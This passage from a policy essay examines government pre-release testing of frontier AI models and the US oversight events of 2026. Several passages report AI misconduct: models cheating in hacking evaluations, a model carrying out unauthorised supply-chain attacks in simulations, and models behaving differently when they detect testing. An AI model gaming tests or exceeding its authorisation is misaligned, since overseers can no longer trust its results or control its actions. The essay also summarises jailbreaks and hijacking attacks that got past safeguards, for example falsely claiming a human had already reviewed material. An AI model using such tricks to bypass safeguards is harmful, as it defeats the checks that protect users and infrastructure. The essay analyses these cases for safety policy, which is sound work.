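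They also disagree about what a successful review achieves. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, and somebody publishes an equally dangerous open model eight months after officials stop a closed one, the officials have only delayed the harm. In the worked example, $r$ would be much smaller than one half. That delay could still help a great deal against hackers if companies used it to patch their systems. Against an engineered pathogen, it would help only if governments used it for DNA screening, better ventilation and vaccine production, all of which they could start now without reviewing models.

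## Can tests before release tell a dangerous model from a safe one?

All of this assumes that testers can find a model's faults in the time they have. If they can't, review still costs the same but prevents very little harm. So far, testers have been good at finding faults but much worse at showing that none are left.

### How a government tests an unreleased model

The depth of testers' access to a model limits what they can find. With black-box access, they can only send the model requests and read its replies, as a customer would. With grey-box access, they also see some of the system's internal workings, such as the scores that the developer's filters give each message. White-box access includes the model's weights. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with unusually deep grey-box access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI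 and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the institute received: prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous conversations.

Attackers would want all this, so the testers must keep it secret. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant such access under one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see, and developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

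The testers then choose which dangers to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public report on its tests of that model, lists three catastrophic hacking scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. Governments contribute their knowledge of attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits them with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how an attack would unfold.

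The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave up too soon. In 2026 AISI reported that letting a model use more computation during a test changed its measured ability, and also how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. Testers therefore want good tools, a large computing budget and a version of the model without safeguards.

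The ability tests range from sets of questions to attacks on simulated networks such as Zero Energy. Their scores can be too high as well as too low. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But a model may have read about known flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Models also cheat, as AISI found in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers have to read the record of what a model did as well as its score.

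Testers check a model's safeguards separately, by turning them back on and trying to get past them, which is called red-teaming. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many forbidden requests, because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new trick for each request.

Someone then compares the results with a threshold, usually one the developer wrote. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Neither "many" nor "hardened" has an exact meaning, so people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the rating.

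Finally, the testers report to the developer, which fixes what it can and may send the new version back for another round. AISI says its safeguard testing is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. It does not list deciding whether a model can be released as a purpose. For Astra, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for launch.

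### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

The clearest success came in 2025, when CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses websites for a user. CAISI's experts first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

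CAISI used its early access to the product to learn how the system worked, but it red-teamed the released version. A review that ended on launch day might have missed the flaws.

AISI worked on biological misuse before and during the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the faults it found were mundane, such as settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

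Both institutes also tested the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. They found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the material could bypass the filters entirely. Another jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness.

These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and a company benefits from looking both cooperative and well defended. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, endorsed them, but mainly by citing the same two blog posts. But the faults they report are specific and rather embarrassing, which makes the accounts easier to believe.

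The cases from 2026 are less reassuring. The Decoder reported that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards that spring. Finding it took about six hours of red-teaming, according to Digital Today, and the jailbreak produced dangerous answers to every malicious request the testers had prepared. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem prevented a final check that it worked.

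GPT-5.6 did no better, even though OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attacks against the model and its safeguards. The best universal jailbreak those attacks found worked 10% of the time at first, and never after repairs. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported and released the model, even though AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

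Some safeguards have become much harder to beat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described two models released six months apart, the later of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. But the institute had found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

All of these repairs were to safeguards and products, and none removed a dangerous ability from a model. In these cases, no government's findings stopped a release. The testing was valuable because it made the models harder to misuse, but it doesn't show whether they were safe to release.

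### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction $p$ of its uses, and testers run $n$ independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

Testers can rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence if a model that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for a small $p$ gives a simple rule:

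$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Running 3,000 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail as many as 100,000 times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
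| 50,319 | 1 in 16,800 | 6,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The second row uses a real test, in which OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, doing 50,319 coding tasks based on work inside the company. OpenAI labelled any misbehaviour by severity and found 42 cases at level 3 and none at level 4. The test was large by the standards of the field, but it can't rule out thousands of level 4 failures a day in a very popular product.

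These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. Most uses of a model, such as rewriting an email, also give it no opportunity to do anything terrible. But the rule holds only if the labelling caught every serious failure and the trials resemble real use, and OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding tasks differ from what customers do.

The assumption of random trials fails when someone is attacking the model. Attackers search for a request that works and then repeat it, so a safeguard that fails once in a million random requests may fail every time for them. Red-teamers search the same way, so they can find in six hours what random trials might never reveal. But an unsuccessful search gives no failure rate, and its result depends on who was looking and what they could see. Four private firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for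 severity. OpenAI, helped by access to the model's reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and then took steps to block them.

### A model's best and its usual performance

Testers also have to decide whether they care about what a model can do once or what it does every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the gap between the two on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. The 544 questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions.

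The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, they had an average chance of 85.8% of answering all four versions of a question correctly four times each (16 out of 16).

A single mistake has a large effect on the stricter score. Suppose a model answers three versions correctly all six times and the fourth version five times out of six. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. If we pick four of its six answers to the fourth version at random, the chance that all four are correct is:

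$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}} = \frac{5}{15} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The model is certain to pass on the other three versions, so its score for the family is 33%.

If the best models' mistakes were scattered at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The actual figure of 85.8% suggests that mistakes cluster on particular questions. A weak spot may be easy to reproduce once a tester finds it, but a test that doesn't include it will make the model look more reliable than it is.

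The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary life, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong in earlier trials. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try. None of the questions involves anything dangerous, but the distinction between best and consistent performance applies directly to safety testing. A hacker can run a model 50 times and use the one attack that works, so tests of dangerous abilities should measure the model's best performance, and a score of 97% could be alarming. A safeguard or a habit of obeying instructions has to work every time, so those tests should measure consistent performance, and the same score could be inadequate.

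Test results also depend on the scenario. Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach. On 28 September, 25 days after the model's release, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations, but anyone who had seen only the first would have been too confident. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

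### What a check at release misses

A company's own staff may use a model for some time before it is ready for release. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can occur even if no outsider ever gets access to a model, and they want audits to cover internal use. The intrusions of summer 2026 were a clear example of this kind of harm.

OpenAI now accepts that a model with Astra's abilities could do serious damage while still in development, even without a malicious user. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the breach of Hugging Face, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It also created an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it widely, restricted use at first, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop the model's work. These are sensible precautions, but the company designed them itself after an incident and can change them.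 AISI has started red-teaming the monitors that some developers use internally, which addresses the danger earlier than a test just before launch.

A model's abilities also keep changing after its release. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026 and by 29 September had added "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's abilities depend on its prompts, tools and connected software. They also note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

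Changing only a model's safeguards can greatly change what it will do. OpenAI offers vetted security professionals more permissive access, called Daybreak Blue, because defenders need to know which flaws matter. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw can be used in an attack. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. The underlying model is the same in both cases, so testers would learn very little from the public version about what someone with a stolen Daybreak account could do.

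### Repeated tests, audits and safety cases

The obvious remedy is to keep testing. OpenAI concluded from its work with the two institutes that ongoing collaboration can go deeper than one-off tests before release. Repeated testing would catch some new faults and check whether old repairs still work, which would have been useful for GPT-5.5. But a rule requiring repeated tests would need a trigger. Testing every small update would overwhelm the testers, but if only a new model name triggered a test, companies could make large changes without one. A reasonable trigger would be a substantial change in a model's abilities, tools or safeguards, though somebody would have to decide what counts as substantial.

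Long-term access creates its own security problem. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) examined the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, evaluators may keep access indefinitely after they no longer need it, because there are no standard procedures for ending it. A hostile state might find it easier to break into a small testing firm than into OpenAI. This is a reason to secure the testers properly, and perhaps to have fewer of them, but not a good reason to rely on developers to test their own models.

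Independent auditors can find out whether a company left unwelcome test results out of its report. Brundage and colleagues describe several levels of assurance that an audit can provide. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which nobody can yet achieve.

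They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason to keep it happy. Their remedies include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises the accounting firms that audit American public companies. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they might benefit from a larger audit industry, but the problems they describe are real.

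The most ambitious remedy is the safety case. AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Instead of asking whether a model passed a list of tests, a reviewer asks the developer to explain why the model is safe enough and to support each step with evidence. A simple case about hacking might run as follows:

1. Without safeguards, the model could help a criminal carry out a major attack.
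2. The safeguards block nearly all such help.
3. When they fail, monitoring detects the abuse before much harm occurs.
4. The company can then cut off access quickly.
5. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

Setting out the argument this way shows reviewers which steps to test. The case for a less capable model could be simpler: it can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. That argument doesn't work for Astra's hacking ability, which OpenAI rates as Critical, so the case for Astra has to rest on steps 2 to 4. AISI has repeatedly broken step 2 in earlier models. Step 3 is uncertain too. The monitoring system for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models is a useful layer of defence, but it caught only 80.6% of the high-risk hacking activity in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

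A safety case can also look stronger than it is. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77% ($0.95^5$). Overlapping protections can do better because an attacker has to beat all of them, but only if they don't fail for the same reason. The developer usually writes the case and chooses the evidence, and officials may miss gaps in the case because it is well organised. The case also can't cover a danger that nobody thought of. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, so reviewers have no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough.

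### What a pass and a fail justify

Tests can give strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended network and the testers have checked that it didn't cheat, it can do that, however many other attempts failed. That justifies stronger safeguards, limits on who can use the full ability, a warning to defenders, and a delay in release while those things happen. OpenAI did most of this with Astra after its own tests. Such a result doesn't show that releasing the model would cause a disaster.

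Failing a test of safeguards justifies repairs, but it can't by itself justify blocking a release. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a rule against releasing any model that can be jailbroken would block every model. Officials would have to consider how much skill and time the jailbreak took, whether the developer would have noticed it, and how dangerous the abilities it unlocks are. A universal jailbreak that takes six hours to develop is a minor problem in a model that can barely hack, but a serious one in a model that can take over a company's network.

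A pass means only that particular testers, with a certain amount of time, computation and access, didn't find a serious problem in one version of the model. It is stronger evidence when the testers put in more effort, and it can reasonably support a cautious release with monitoring and further tests. It doesn't justify telling the public that the model is safe, relaxing the monitoring, or shielding the developer from liability if something goes wrong.

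## Can a government be trusted to decide who gets a new model?

Somebody has to decide what to do with test results this uncertain. If government officials decide, a company's most valuable product depends on people who may dislike the company or want something from it. The best evidence of how serious this danger is comes from the United States in 2026, where the government held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI within a month, without a law written for the purpose.

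### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The White House had called off an earlier signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Lawfare reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and passed on a fear in the industry that "voluntary" review would turn into licensing. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, an earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model.

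The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a shorter process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
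3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does. A developer that followed every step could therefore wait much longer than a month before a public launch. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model could be alarmingly good at biology without qualifying.

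The clause on licensing provides only that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. So the order gives officials no new power to block a release, but it doesn't remove any power they already had, and another clause expressly preserves agencies' existing authority. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

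A developer that disagrees with the NSA director has little recourse. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the record is classified and the order defines no standard for designation, which leaves participating developers with "limited ability to challenge" the result. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), notes that an intelligence agency makes the decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency does. But it is also used to working in secret, and it has its own uses for a model that can break into foreign networks.

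### The framework nobody published

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In early August the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not release the framework. Many people had expected to read it, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*) that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everybody just because it was unclassified.

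Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the evaluation framework. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies that were not invited had to guess what it contained.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It doesn't cover open models or restrict them after release. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

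During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and someone keeps detailed logs of who uses it. The public knows too little about the process to tell whether "employees" means the government's staff or the developer's. Limits on government staff would protect the developer's secrets, which the order already requires. Limits on the developer's staff would be a much bigger step, because they would restrict internal use, the stage when the summer's break-ins happened. The company would also lose a month of using its best model for its own research.

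The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking. Without the framework, outsiders can't compare how officials treated Astra with how they treated a weaker OpenAI model in June.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic had just released to the public. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

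The two sides disagree about why this happened. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known weaknesses, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its last point fits the British evidence that testers have found weaknesses in every system they examined.

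The administration says Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic failed to take them seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, was asked about this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but he insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI, the federal testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments. But in June officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, so outsiders could not check his account.

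The legal authority was shaky. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials regularly send such letters to firms selling chips to particular customers in China, but had never used one this broadly. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the restriction covered foreigners from every country.

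It is not even clear that answering a user's question counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But Fable's users receive only its replies, never its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had stated in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

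Commerce's best answer is probably that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on an enormous number of Fable's replies, which is called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where an engineer can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June.

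The restrictions ended before any court had to settle the matter. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. In his first letter he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" but did not explain what had changed, so other developers can't learn from the case which safeguards would have been enough.

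Some people suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out. In February the Department of War had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the department use its technology for "any lawful purpose". There is little public evidence of retaliation. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and before they ended, the administration had also held back a model from Anthropic's main rival. But officials gave so few reasons that the suspicion was very hard to disprove.

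### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

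Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and officials gave feedback. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want the process to become the "long-term default". In OpenAI's own tests, the model fell short of the Critical level for hacking. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

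Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the wider launch a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

About a week later, CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, the companies had chosen their own partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and the White House's reply that participation was voluntary. The decisions reportedly went through a new programme called Gold Eagle, which Quartz (2026) described as a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse set up by the executive order, however, is meant to coordinate the search for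 software flaws and the distribution of patches. On the choice of partners, the order provides only for developers to "collaborate" with the government.

The White House was right that no statute required OpenAI to wait, but the companies probably did not feel free to refuse. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and Kessler made the connection publicly in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. His answer is better evidence than any of the leaks because he was a responsible official speaking on the record.

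### Who controls the testers?

Officials making decisions like these would benefit from a competent body that reports the facts whether or not they suit the president. CAISI was the obvious candidate. It is small, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Still, neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it.

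The centre has lost two directors this year. The administration fired the first within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Their offices were the two that had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and Cairncross was among the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing.

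In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026), that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials. The centre still had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics told the news agency they feared the White House might politicise the centre's work, or that someone might soften its findings to please the industry.

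The case for the move is reasonable. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. The AP also found people who thought the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Even an independent tester isn't much use if nobody pays attention to its findings. But the centre could have had the president's attention and still published its results. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but the public would have no way of noticing if it did.

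### An unusual alliance of critics

People who want less regulation and people who want more have made similar complaints. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout praised it for rejecting mandatory licensing. But in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warned that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could turn voluntary review into de facto gatekeeping and give future administrations too much leverage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) went further, calling the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the secrecy would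 harm both trust and innovation.

On the left, the Center for American Progress also used the word "licensing" and tied its objection to what it called Trump's history of corruption and retaliation. The AI Now Institute, which is generally critical of the industry, worries that the secrecy protects the companies. Its senior fellow Aya Ibrahim said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" or see which firms helped shape the framework.

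The charge of de facto licensing seems right about June and July, though the informal process was worse in one respect than the formal licensing that the order rules out. In an ordinary licensing system, a company knows what to submit and who will decide, and it can usually appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic had to satisfy officials without any of that.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants to keep the oversight and make it public. It argued that keeping the framework secret shut out Congress, independent experts and the public. ARI and other groups had already asked the administration for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach and a "clear rules-based process" for assessing advanced systems. In September, ARI, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a civil liberties group) and others signed a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which warned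 that the government would lose public trust without accountability.

Many investors and executives want much the same thing, for commercial reasons. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules for everyone.

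### The case for secrecy and speed

The administration acted because officials feared that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, would use the models to find flaws in American software, as DW reported. The evidence on hacking makes this a reasonable fear.

Speed matters when a model is already on sale, because a serious jailbreak can spread in an afternoon, while a federal regulation usually takes many months to write. An is-informed letter avoids that delay. Kessler explained that the bureau can send one without the sign-off it would seek from the State, Defense and Energy departments for a licence application. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

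Some secrecy is justified too. A published hacking benchmark would show foreign governments which attacks American intelligence knows about. Developers could also train their models to do badly on the published questions so that the models stay below the threshold. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned Axios that companies might try to game any benchmark that regulators relied on.

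But these arguments don't justify everything the administration did. The need for speed justifies suspending a model for a few days while officials hear the company's side, but not still giving no reasons on the eighteenth day. Officials can also keep the test questions secret and publish the rest of the framework, since a foreign spy would gain little from knowing how long a review takes or how a company can ask for a second opinion. The official who explained the decision not to publish didn't claim that the document would help an enemy.

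### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

Some people object to prior approval because they consider publishing a model to be speech, and they argue that the First Amendment forbids the government to require permission for it. American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraint", which means restricting speech before it occurs. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state film board had to decide quickly and go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film.

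The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting the code online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own program, sued. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But a year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code was speech but reasoned that the government could still regulate what the code did.

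Model weights are a harder case than source code, which a programmer can read and learn from. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights, but researchers do publish them for others to study, and a model's answers are in words. No Supreme Court ruling settles which of these points matters more. A judge could avoid the constitutional question, however. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that export rules exempt widely disseminated software and that the sanctions laws exempt "informational materials", an exemption Legion Legaltech has already invoked.

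The objection is strongest against a rule requiring a licence to publish weights. It is much weaker against a requirement to test a model and hand over the results, because that doesn't stop anyone from publishing. It is also weaker when a company sells access to a closed model and officials want to limit its use for hacking. Since the federal framework leaves out open models, the administration has so far avoided the policy most likely to lose in court.

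A different free-speech worry, which also applies to closed models, is that officials who can delay a model for security reasons could hint that the review would go faster if the model's political answers changed. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech they dislike, but a company has to be willing to sue to enforce that rule. The White House recognised the danger in March, when its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urged Congress to bar agencies from coercing AI providers over content for partisan reasons, and to give Americans a means of redress. The concerns officials raised in June and July were about hacking, not politics, but secret criteria would make this kind of abuse hard to detect.

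### Would a civilian agency do better?

The main alternative is for Congress to give the job to a civilian agency that works to published criteria. Transformer argues for turning the testing centre into a real agency, and in August ARI released a blueprint for federal oversight. Rocco's announcement of the blueprint quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, who compared AI developers with carmakers, banks and drug companies, all of which already have clear federal rules. Anthropic also wants a legal process. On the day it lost Fable, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

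Such an agency would have handled the events of 2026 differently, but not perfectly:

| What happened | What a published law could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce cut off Fable by private letter | Officials would have to give reasons, hear the company and defend the order in court | They could still misjudge how serious a jailbreak is |
| Officials vetted GPT-5.6's customers one by one | Known rules on who qualifies, and a deadline after which the company may launch | While access is limited, somebody has to choose who goes first |
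| The NSA director designates models using a secret test | Outside experts with security clearance could check the result | The developer could not see all the evidence |
| The White House took charge of the testers | A legal duty to publish findings, with the testers separate from whoever makes the decision | The president would still have great influence over who leads the agency |

The last column lists the faults that any kind of oversight has. Anyone who judges whether a model's abilities are dangerous will sometimes be wrong, and anyone who rations access will be lobbied by those who want it. Private control has the same faults. When Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own partners, a hospital they left out had no right of appeal either. A government's choices are more worrying because it can punish a company in many other ways, but a law can at least give the hospital and the company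 somewhere to complain.

The third column also shows that calling an agency "civilian" solves very little by itself. The testing centre was already civilian, and the administration still moved its staff. The Commerce Department, which sent the letter to Anthropic, is also civilian. Congress could try to protect an agency's director from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing its power to do that. Duties written into law are probably a better protection, because a court can enforce a deadline or a requirement to give reasons no matter who runs the agency.

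Published criteria cover only the dangers officials already know about, and a new model may be dangerous in some other way. A law would therefore need an emergency power for cases the criteria don't cover, and officials could abuse that power. The usual answer is to make emergency orders expire unless officials justify them, as the FRONTIER Act would. Under such a rule, Commerce could still have stopped Fable on a Friday afternoon, but it would soon have had to present its evidence or let the order expire.

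Congress may take years to agree on such a law. The White House could publish the unclassified parts of its framework now, and add a deadline and a way for developers to contest a decision. That would still leave the president with a great deal of power, but companies and the public could at least see when officials broke their own rules.

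## Should models that anyone can download face the same checks?

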